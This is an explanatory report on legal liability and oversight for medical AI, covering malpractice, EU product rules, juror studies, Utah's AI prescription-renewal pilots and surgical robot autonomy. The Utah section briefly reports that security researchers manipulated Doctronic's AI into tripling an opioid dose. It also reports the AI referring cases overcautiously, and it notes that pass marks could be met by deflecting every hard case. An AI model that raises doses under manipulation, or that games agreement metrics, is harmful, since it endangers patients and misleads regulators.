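A surgeon is most exposed to liability when he accepts advice that a prudent colleague would have rejected. He may also be liable for misusing a sound tool, for example by applying a risk score validated for planned hernia repairs to an emergency trauma patient. If he recommended an operation because of an output he couldn't explain, a patient who suffers a complication might argue that she never gave informed consent.

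Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals should certify surgeons for particular AI tools, and that a surgeon who didn't tell the patient he was uncertified could then breach the duty to obtain informed consent, even if he operated well. That would give patients a clear fact to rely on. But patients could also sue over a missing certificate that had little to do with how they were harmed.

A hospital can be negligent if it buys an unsuitable system, fails to install updates or keeps using a system whose performance has declined. As the surgeon's employer, it may also have to pay for his mistakes. The hospital's own records may be the best evidence against it in a claim about a particular system. If they show that staff noticed in March that the calculator was underestimating deaths, and Ellen died in June, her daughter would probably not need an expert on machine learning to prove that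 the hospital knew about the problem.

The developer may be liable if it designed or tested the tool badly, or if it failed to warn users of a known limitation. The warning has to reach the people who use the tool. If the developer knew that nobody had validated it in frail patients but said so only in a technical appendix, a court might have to decide whether that was enough. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of review, but most AI devices reached the market by an easier route that doesn't bring this protection.

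Several of these failures can combine. The white paper uses the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each layer of protection has holes and harm gets through when the holes line up. If a developer trains an overlay only on clear images, a hospital skips its own testing, and a surgeon accepts a wrong marking and cuts the bile duct, a court could hold all three liable.

A contract between the developer and the hospital may determine who finally pays the damages. The developer can disclaim liability or include an indemnity clause that requires the hospital to reimburse it. Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and finds the developer 70% at fault and the hospital 30%. Under a broad indemnity clause, the hospital could have to pay the developer's $1.4 million as well as its own $600,000. The patient still receives her money, but the developer loses a financial reason to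 prevent further errors, even though only the developer can see the system's failures across all its customers. A small hospital may have little power to refuse such a clause.

### Few court rulings

Hashimoto and colleagues describe legal precedent on surgical AI as scarce. This is partly because few malpractice claims reach a jury. Many more settle, and other surgeons and hospitals cannot learn from a settlement what a court would have decided.

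The two lawsuits over the TruDi sinus-surgery system could help clarify who is liable, although the claimants will find it hard to trace their injuries to the AI. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, cites a recall of the system and describes liability as unresolved. A recall may help a claimant, but it doesn't show that the recalled fault was present in her operation or caused her injury.

### Europe's new product liability rules

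The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, changes the rules for suing developers and replaces a directive from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, so for some years a patient's rights could depend on when the developer first sold the software.

Product liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove that a defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) pointed out in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that it was uncertain under the old rules whether software on its own counted as a product. The new directive classes software, including AI, as a product. A developer can also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update.

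Two further changes concern evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

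This would help Ellen's daughter a great deal if the calculator had a fault that the developer could see and she could not, but much less if it made one of its expected errors. Holm and colleagues imagine two AI systems that each correctly identify 97% of patients with a dangerous cancer, but miss different patients because they work differently. A patient missed by the first system can't prove it was defective by showing that the second would have detected her cancer, since the second misses other patients just as often.

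Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence for that kind of product. The directive doesn't cover a surgeon's own mistakes, which fall under each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make such fault-based claims easier to prove when they involve AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

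National laws also matter because, if a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Whom surgeons and the public blame

Legal rules leave a lot to judgement, and in the United States a jury may make that judgement. Even when a claim settles, the amount depends on what the lawyers think a jury would do.

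Respondents to the survey by Khullar and colleagues most often said they would hold clinicians liable for an AI-related error. Only 22.6% of the public and 29.2% of physicians would hold the healthcare organisation liable.

Surgeons in Duffourc's focus groups doubted that AI manufacturers would be liable, and they recognised that AI might change the standard of care. They had volunteered through professional networks, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

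Surgeons' worry about liability seems to fall with seniority. In an Irish survey, *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, 71.1% of surgical trainees reported moderate to extreme concern, whereas 64.3% of consultants reported slight concern or none. Trainees will spend more of their careers working with AI and are less able to overrule it when a senior colleague or a hospital policy favours it. Most respondents at every level thought responsibility for a complication should be shared.

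### Jurors and a chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined how potential jurors judge a specific case, whereas surveys cover errors in general. In March 2020, a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

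| | Physician accepts | Physician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends the standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| AI recommends the unusual dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Averaged over the table, following the AI raised the ratings by 1.22 points and giving the standard dose raised them by 0.68. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, a physician could do only one of these. The physician who followed the AI and gave five times the usual amount was rated slightly higher than the one who refused. This contradicts the scholars who expected the usual treatment to be the safe choice.

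The comparison doesn't fully separate whether physicians followed the advice from whether the advice was good. The patient was harmed in every case, so physicians who accepted the advice had followed bad advice, while those who rejected it had ignored advice that would apparently have prevented the harm. Participants may have been punishing physicians for ignoring a good warning rather than for disobeying a machine. Real juries would face the same problem, though, because patients who aren't harmed don't sue.

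Tobia and colleagues also excluded about a third of the participants for failing comprehension checks. More people remained in the groups where the physician accepted the advice (761) than where the physician rejected it (595), so the exclusions may have altered the comparison a little, although the results held when the researchers included everyone. A larger limitation is that participants rated reasonableness instead of reaching a verdict at a trial, where they would have heard opposing experts and deliberated with other jurors.

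### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

In radiology, the AI's output can become evidence against the doctor. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI had detected it. Telling them the AI's error rates softened that judgement. This makes sense, because dismissing an alarm is less careless when the system is usually wrong.

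Some of the same researchers then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how mock jurors judged the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the case, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports 282 participants. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion.

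A second reading is evidence of diligence, so jurors had some reason to be more lenient. But a hospital could adopt double reading for legal protection and gain little accuracy, since in Pesapane's experiment deciding first did little to protect radiologists from wrong advice. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI also missed the abnormality.

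### When people blame the hospital

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues studied reactions to the hospital instead of the doctor. In their first study, 299 participants, nearly all British, held a hospital more responsible for harm when AI alone was involved (5.80) than when a physician worked with AI (5.10) or without it (4.67).

The second study, with 602 people, divided the collaboration into three kinds. The table gives average ratings, where higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of acting.

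| Who was involved | Hospital responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| "Autonomous" collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| "Sequential" collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| "Interactive" collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration clearly reduced the blame placed on the hospital. The other two arrangements also involved a physician, but the hospital was blamed no less than if it had used AI alone, or the difference was too small to rule out chance. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect the public to blame it less just because a doctor signed off on an AI's decision.

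The Institute of Metabolic Science at Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, summarises the result as a general reduction in negative reactions. That is right for responsibility and complaints, but the result is less clear for legal action, which matters most to a hospital's insurer. Interactive collaboration closed about 60% of the gap in legal action between AI and a physician alone, and chance could explain that change. The participants were also imagining what they would do, and in practice few injured patients sue.

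These findings can be reconciled with those of Tobia and colleagues. In the chemotherapy experiment, every physician had AI advice and jurors judged the physician's response to it, whereas Choi and colleagues compared care with and without AI. A physician who follows an AI may pass some of the blame to the hospital that bought it, but neither experiment measured both at once.

### The incentive for a clinician who doubts the AI

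A surgeon's legal risk depends on two probabilities, that the patient comes to harm and that a court then finds him liable. The experiments concern only the second. Suppose he doubts the program's advice and thinks that following it carries a 6% risk of serious harm, compared with 4% if he rejects it. Suppose also that juries would find against him in 30% of cases where he had followed the advice and 50% where he had rejected it. (Both figures are invented, since nobody has measured real verdicts.) Over 1,000 such patients:

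follow: 60 harmed, 60 × 0.3 = 18 verdicts against him
reject: 40 harmed, 40 × 0.5 = 20 verdicts against him

The doctor is legally safer following advice he believes is worse, even though 20 more patients come to harm. With these figures, rejecting the advice protects him only when following it is more than 1.67 times as dangerous (50 ÷ 30). Tobia and colleagues accept that a large enough difference in harm should outweigh the legal incentive. The incentive is a problem when the differences are smaller, as they probably are more often.

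Few surgeons would make this calculation openly, and insurance usually pays the award. But hospitals give the surgeon the final say because he may notice when the software is wrong, and this incentive makes him less likely to act on what he notices. The incentive could reverse where juries distrust AI. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) explain in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* that doctors who have legal protection when they use AI will rely on it more, even when its advice is counterintuitive, whereas doctors who risk liability for any unusual treatment will reject such advice even when it is correct.

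The safest course for a surgeon who doubts the AI's advice is to look again and write down why they disagree. A hospital can help by giving surgeons the system's error rates and promising in writing to defend those who give reasons for disagreeing with it.

### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues think it would be better to stop asking who was at fault. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI about a patient with chest pain. She has learned, correctly, that the AI is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The AI gives a 76% probability to one condition and recommends the matching treatment. The patient actually has a rarer condition, for which that treatment is dangerous.

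The doctor probably wasn't negligent, because a careful doctor would have done the same. The developer may not have been either, since no one could have foreseen this particular error. If neither was negligent, the patient gets no compensation. As AI improves, there should be fewer such injuries, but a larger share of the injured may be unable to prove that anyone was at fault.

New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme since 1974, and Sweden and Denmark have their own. Injured patients in New Zealand can't sue for damages. Instead, they apply to a public fund financed by levies and taxes, and must show that treatment caused an injury that wasn't a necessary part or ordinary consequence of that treatment. From 1992 to 2005, the scheme also required proof of medical error. After the government dropped that condition, more patients received compensation and the cost rose.

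Cost is the most common reason other countries don't copy the scheme. Another objection is that no-fault compensation weakens the deterrent effect of lawsuits. Holm and colleagues suggest that developers could contribute to the fund, which could also recover money from them after a design failure. Developers, who are best able to fix the software, would then have a financial reason to do so, and the patient wouldn't have to wait for the fund to recover the money.

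A no-fault scheme would suit the patient with chest pain and a patient whose surgeon cut the wrong duct while guided by a misleading overlay. It would suit Ellen less well, because death is a known risk of her operation and a fund might decide that hers was not unexpected. If the calculator had shown 10% when her true risk was 30%, her death would be even less surprising medically, although she might have chosen differently had she known the correct figure. If the 8% cut-off had kept her from surgery, the fund would have to decide whether she should have had the operation, which is very close to deciding whether somebody was at fault.

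Her daughter would also not learn what happened through the scheme alone. New Zealand deals with that separately, through a commissioner who investigates complaints about care.

### Records that show what the AI did

Whoever investigates Ellen's death needs to know what the program displayed and when. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* (2026), by F. A. Mastari, proposes what a system should record so that an outsider can reconstruct its part in a decision. For a program that answers clinical questions, the record would include the software version, the guideline passage and edition it used, the rule that allowed or blocked an answer, and any time the clinician overrode it. It would also show when and why the program declined to answer. In Ellen's case, investigators would also want the data that went into the calculator and the surgeon's reasons.

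The log should reveal tampering. In Mastari's design, a computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and includes it in the next entry. If someone changes Tuesday's entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's. A person who controls the whole log could still recalculate every code from Tuesday onwards, so an outside party should hold a dated copy of some of the codes. The method also can't detect an entry that was false when the system made it.

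Software that analyses video during an operation can't stop to write a complete record of every frame. Mastari would let it save important events slightly later or in small batches. Each use would need its own test of how much delay is acceptable.

Mastari runs a company that developed specifications of this kind, and the proposal includes no clinical data. Such records are still needed, and the new European rules strengthen the case for them, because a developer that can't produce evidence when a court orders it may face a presumption that its product was defective.

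A perfect log would show that the screen displayed "10%" at 9:14, but not whether the surgeon believed it or what he would have done without it, which are two of the hardest questions. If the hospital had asked him to enter his own estimate before he saw the figure, the log would contain at least part of the answer.

Surgeons may not welcome such records. In the radiology experiments, people judged the doctor more harshly when they knew the AI had found the abnormality, and a log would supply that evidence in every case. But it would also protect a surgeon who had recorded a good reason for disagreeing with the AI. In fairness to the surgeon, the hospital should also have to produce the system's error rates, so that a jury considering a missed warning also sees the false alarms the surgeon was right to ignore.

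## Where may AI act without a clinician's approval, and on what conditions?

Most of the lawsuits and experiments described so far involve a doctor who accepted or rejected a program's advice. In a few settings, however, regulators let software complete a medical task without a doctor. Software has screened eyes this way since 2018, and in 2026 Utah began working towards AI that renews prescriptions unsupervised. Some surgical robots remove tissue from patients, but only according to a surgeon's plan.

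### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye, and early treatment often prevents blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for this damage. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends that the patient either see an eye specialist or come back in a year, without a doctor checking the result first.

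In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients had more than mild retinopathy, the system would send 174 of them to a specialist and miss 26. It would also send 74 patients who don't need to go.

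AI autonomy is easy to justify here because the question has a correct answer that hardly depends on the patient's values, and the software selects patients for referral to a specialist, not for treatment. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually develops slowly enough for next year's screening to catch it, provided the patient returns.

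### The Utah prescription pilot

Doctronic is a company whose AI chats with people about their health. Its agreement with Utah goes further than eye screening, because the software would decide whether a patient keeps taking a drug. The state announced the pilot on 6 January in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the two sides signed the agreement in October 2025 and the service went live in mid-December.

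The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, allows the software to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries. Many are fairly harmless, such as vitamin D and hay fever tablets, but others are antidepressants, diabetes drugs and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

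Suppose that Ellen, before her operation, takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat and is running out.

1. She proves her identity and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent version.
2. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses or overdue blood tests.
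3. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If they fit, it recommends a renewal. If her case is complex or the information conflicts, it passes her to a doctor.
4. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Ellen can also ask for a doctor at any point.

Doctors do less checking as the pilot advances. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal after the software has sent it. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can advance. The change is sensible because successful renewals of hay fever tablets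 don't show that the software can handle blood thinners.

### Who is liable in Utah

The agreement protects Doctronic from some state enforcement but not from lawsuits. Utah's licensing division promises not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice if it keeps to the terms. It makes a similar promise to doctors whose only role in a renewal is to be named as the prescriber. If a renewal harmed Ellen, she could still sue. Companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use.

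Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, found the contract unclear about what Doctronic would owe an injured patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah later listed clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot.

The named doctor's role remains odd. The state assures patients that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", but once doctors review only a sample, most renewals would carry the name of someone who had never looked at them. Parsons and Rodman think that this kind of signature cannot amount to owning a decision.

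### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. It also argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a condition that causes internal bleeding. When he sees patients after six months, he often finds something has changed, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

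The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe and effective. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become episodic.

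Doctronic's founders think the critics are comparing AI with the wrong alternative. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, they write that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because patients who can't get a timely renewal go without their medicine. The company also points out that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the software's eight-part questioning may be more thorough than what it replaces. The board's standard is how a careful doctor handles a refill, not the common practice Doctronic describes. The published results don't include the comparison with ordinary renewals that would be needed to settle the dispute.

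### What five months of results show

According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who thought this appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious the rest of the time. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
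| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The AI did more than approve every renewal. If the doctors would have renewed the 87 prescriptions it was overcautious about, they would have renewed 742 of the 1,000. They would therefore have agreed with about 74% of the recommendations from a program that approved every renewal, compared with 91% of Doctronic's.

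The 65 cases in the top row are more worrying. The doctors thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed something more before renewal (193 + 65), and the AI would have approved 65 of them, about one in four. In the second phase, prescriptions like these would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them. Most were probably not dangerous. The doctors typically wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and the state judged the risk to be generally mild in cases where the AI and the doctors disagreed.

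High agreement would not prove that the renewals were safe either, because the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If Ellen had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, but didn't mention them and the AI didn't ask, both the AI and the doctor would approve her apixaban, and the results would count this as agreement. Access to her medical records could reveal some of what she left out. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require such access.

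The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they were judging a recommendation the AI had already made. As the experiments on automation bias suggest, some of them may have agreed with it too readily. A better test would have independent doctors interview a sample of patients themselves without seeing the AI's recommendation.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This makes the 91% agreement rate look better, since no program could agree with every doctor when doctors differ. But it could also mean that doctors judge these requests inconsistently. The AI's mistakes could also be more serious than a doctor's, even if the rate of disagreement is the same.

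Rare harms are the hardest to rule out. If none of *n* patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 250 renewals of blood thinners without a serious bleed, the true rate of serious bleeds could be as high as 1.2%, or one in 83. After 1,250, it could still be as high as one in 417, which would be far too high for something the software might do thousands of times a month.

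The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. PYMNTS reports that security researchers got Doctronic's AI to triple a patient's opioid dose, although the renewal service has hard stops to prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs.

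All of these results come from renewals that a doctor had to approve, so they give only indirect evidence about an AI that works alone. The agreement's initial term ran until October 2026, and the office must make a new decision for the pilot to continue after that.

### Newer pilots and other states

Utah has set stricter tests for a second company, Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs for stable patients. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement with Utah includes the same kind of benchmark but sets no pass mark. Its 91% result would fail Legion's test if a request for more information counts as a disagreement.

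A company can meet a high pass mark, however, by having the AI refer every slightly difficult case to a doctor. A program that handled only the easiest tenth of requests might reach 99% agreement and save doctors very little work. Reviewers could also inflate the rate by agreeing with the AI too readily because they know how much depends on it. The pass mark therefore means little without the share of cases the AI handles and some independent check on the reviewers.

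Utah has also begun to let AI issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI examines photographs of an adult's face and prescribes creams for acne. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor checks its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample each week. The AI can choose only from approved treatments and must turn away severe cases and pregnant women. Under the state's rules for this kind of pilot, doctors go back to reviewing every prescription if there is a severe adverse event. This condition is useful because it makes the AI's authority easy to withdraw.

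The pilot that only issues refills may well be riskier than Nolla's. Nolla's AI makes a new diagnosis, which is a larger step than renewing a drug, but a bad reaction to a cream is usually milder than a bleed caused by a renewed drug.

In October 2026 Utah also approved pilots for prescription refills by August AI and pelvic floor exercise plans by Expect Fitness. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that these pilots could eventually provide care without human review. The state has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

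Arizona, Texas and Delaware have created similar programmes for waiving rules, according to Hooper Lundy, a law firm. Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills to license autonomous AI providers. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act would let AI prescribe drugs where a state authorises it, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. The bill was still in committee in April 2026.

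### How much can a surgical robot do alone?

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots in *Medical robotics*.

| Level | What the robot does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Everything else |
| 1 | Steadies or guides the surgeon's hand | Keep continuous control |
| 2 | Completes a set task, such as a row of stitches | Choose the task, start it and watch |
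| 3 | Plans a task and carries it out | Choose or approve the plan |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions and carries them out | Supervise |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation | Nothing |

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) rated these robots on a version of this scale. Most were at level 1, and none was above level 3.

Even a robot with a low level of autonomy can take irreversible action. In one treatment for an enlarged prostate, the surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and a robot then cuts it away with a jet of water while the surgeon watches, ready to stop it. The tissue can't be put back, but the surgeon makes the irreversible decision by choosing whether to operate and where to cut.

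The best-known recent experiment gave a robot more freedom, but did not involve a patient. In *SRT-H* (2025), a team at Johns Hopkins University trained a robot on about 17 hours of demonstrations by people. One AI model uses camera images to produce instructions in plain words, such as which tube to clip next, and another turns them into movements. The team tested the robot on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which had been used in training. In all eight tests, it completed the 17 steps needed to grasp the gallbladder, clip the duct and the artery, and cut both. It made around six errors per gallbladder on average, such as a poor grip, but corrected them without help, and people only changed its instruments.

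The self-correction is impressive, because earlier robots mostly followed fixed plans and couldn't recover when the tissue moved. But eight successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The experiment also left out the most dangerous part of the operation. The robot started after the dissection that exposes the duct and artery, during which surgeons tend to misread the anatomy. A dead pig's organs don't bleed, move with breathing or carry scars from repeated infections. The robot also didn't decide whether anyone needed surgery. It performed an irreversible act without human control, but nobody could be harmed.

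In *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (2022), an earlier robot from the same university sewed together the cut ends of living pigs' intestines under human supervision. The stitching is difficult, but a supervisor can inspect and redo a stitch. Since nobody can undo a cut, results from the two tasks can't simply be combined.

### What regulators require

Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from FDA review under the agency's 2026 guidance, but the guidance does not prohibit other software from acting alone. Eye-screening software isn't exempt, because it analyses images and no clinician reviews its answer, so its maker had to seek authorisation. By the same reasoning, the software in the later phases in Utah would not be exempt.

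Utah argues that prescribing belongs to the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, counters in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) that the FDA's own guidance documents make this use of AI a medical device. Sara Gerke, a law professor, raised the same question of federal authority about Nolla's acne pilot, since a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, so the question has little practical effect for now.

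Bressman would prefer to license AI the way states license doctors, with national entry standards and continued monitoring. He argues that a device review suits software with one narrow task, whereas a language model can read test results, adjust doses and counsel patients. The comparison with doctors is helpful but incomplete. A medical degree is good evidence of competence partly because people who are good at some medical tasks tend to be good at others. An AI may pass the same examinations and still fail at something any junior doctor could do, so its licence would have to list the tasks it covers, as Utah's agreements do.

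Updates are another difficulty when a system has been given authority because of its past results, since those results come from a particular version. Mello has a similar worry about Utah, that once customers have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Leivaditis and colleagues point to 2025 FDA guidance under which developers can describe planned changes in advance, along with how they will test them.

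The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. They must also help those people remain aware of automation bias. The Act, passed in 2024, set August 2027 as the date these duties would begin to apply to medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

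The Act requires human oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. For eye screening, a clinic could perhaps meet this duty with trained staff who monitor the results and can switch the software off. The same arrangement would be useless for a robot about to cut the wrong duct unless somebody could recognise the error and stop the robot in time.

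### Conditions for going further

The AMA has made the strictest proposal. At its annual meeting in June 2026, it adopted a policy that AI should serve as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", with physicians overseeing any use in patient care. It also opposes insurers using AI in place of a physician's review when they decide what to cover.

A rule like this is simple, and it prevents companies from gradually removing the doctor. But it depends on the software's formal role, so a doctor who approves 200 renewals an hour technically complies, although the policy does ask for meaningful oversight. Read literally, the rule would also prohibit autonomous eye screening, for which the AMA itself has maintained a billing code since 2021. Some patients who would otherwise have no screening could lose their sight as a result.

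Others would give AI more authority as evidence of its reliability grows. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels. At first, the AI monitors for problems and alerts people. Once it has proved reliable, it may make recommendations that people review. It may act directly only after convincing evidence of safe, stable behaviour, and then only within a narrow task and under continued supervision. The paper doesn't specify how much evidence each step would need. All three authors list an affiliation with a company, healthPrecision.

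Utah's pilots already follow this pattern. While doctors approve every renewal, they catch the AI's errors, so the state learns how often doctors object but not what would have happened to the patients without their review. Patients may also behave differently once they know that no doctor will check their renewals. The state therefore has to take some risk to learn whether the next phase is safe. It can limit that risk by starting with drugs for which a mistake does little harm, and by moving one group of drugs to that phase at a time.

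Leivaditis and colleagues instead propose a set of questions about each decision. Their Ethical Heart Team Framework has four gates that an AI's output must pass before it may influence treatment. They illustrate it with an invented patient who has advanced heart failure and may need a transplant, and a model that predicts a high risk of death after a transplant.

1. **Applicability.** The team asks whether anyone has tested the model on patients like this one, and whether its makers intended it for choosing transplant candidates. A model built to plan care after a transplant could fail here even if it predicts deaths well.
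2. **Epistemic sufficiency.** The team asks whether it understands enough to rely on the figure. It looks at the uncertainty and at what drives the prediction. If the main reason is poor kidney function that doctors expect to improve, the risk may soon be out of date.
3. **Equity and downstream consequence.** The team asks how well the model works for the patient's group and what a mistake would do. A falsely high risk could cost this patient a heart, so a score that nobody has tested in the group can't exclude anyone automatically.
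4. **Human deliberation and patient alignment.** The team weighs the prediction against its own assessment, the alternatives and what the patient wants. It then accepts, modifies or rejects the output.

Even if the model passes every gate and predicts a high risk of death after a transplant, the patient might still receive a heart, because near-certain death without one may be worse. A patient with an acceptable predicted risk might also decline the operation.

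The framework, also untested, assumes a team with time to talk. That suits transplant decisions, which hospitals already discuss in meetings, but not routine ones such as renewing a prescription for hay fever tablets. Leivaditis and colleagues allow for this by matching the scrutiny to the stakes. Low-consequence automation may need only routine testing and monitoring, whereas a system capable of irreversible action needs prospective evidence of safety, immediate human override, a way to rescue the patient and continuous surveillance.

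Applied to Utah and to the operating room, the three proposals would allow roughly the following.

| | Renewals in Utah | Operating room |
|---|---|---|
| AMA policy | Only the first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal | Advice, and robots that carry out a surgeon's plan |
| Staged autonomy | All three phases, if the results of each justify the next | Advice now, and later a narrow task such as clipping, if trials support it |
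| Four gates | Routine monitoring for low-risk drugs, but a clinician's judgement where a mistake could do serious harm, as with blood thinners | Advice that passes the gates, and irreversible action only with trial evidence, override and a means of rescue |

They disagree most about low-risk renewals. The AMA's rule seems too strict for these, at least if independent checks confirm that the AI does as well as ordinary practice. A patient who runs out of hay fever tablets gains little from a doctor's approval. Blood thinners are harder to judge, because a renewal that should have waited can harm a patient, but so can a gap in treatment, which can lead to a stroke. For those drugs, Utah would need to count bleeds and strokes rather than how often the AI agrees with doctors.

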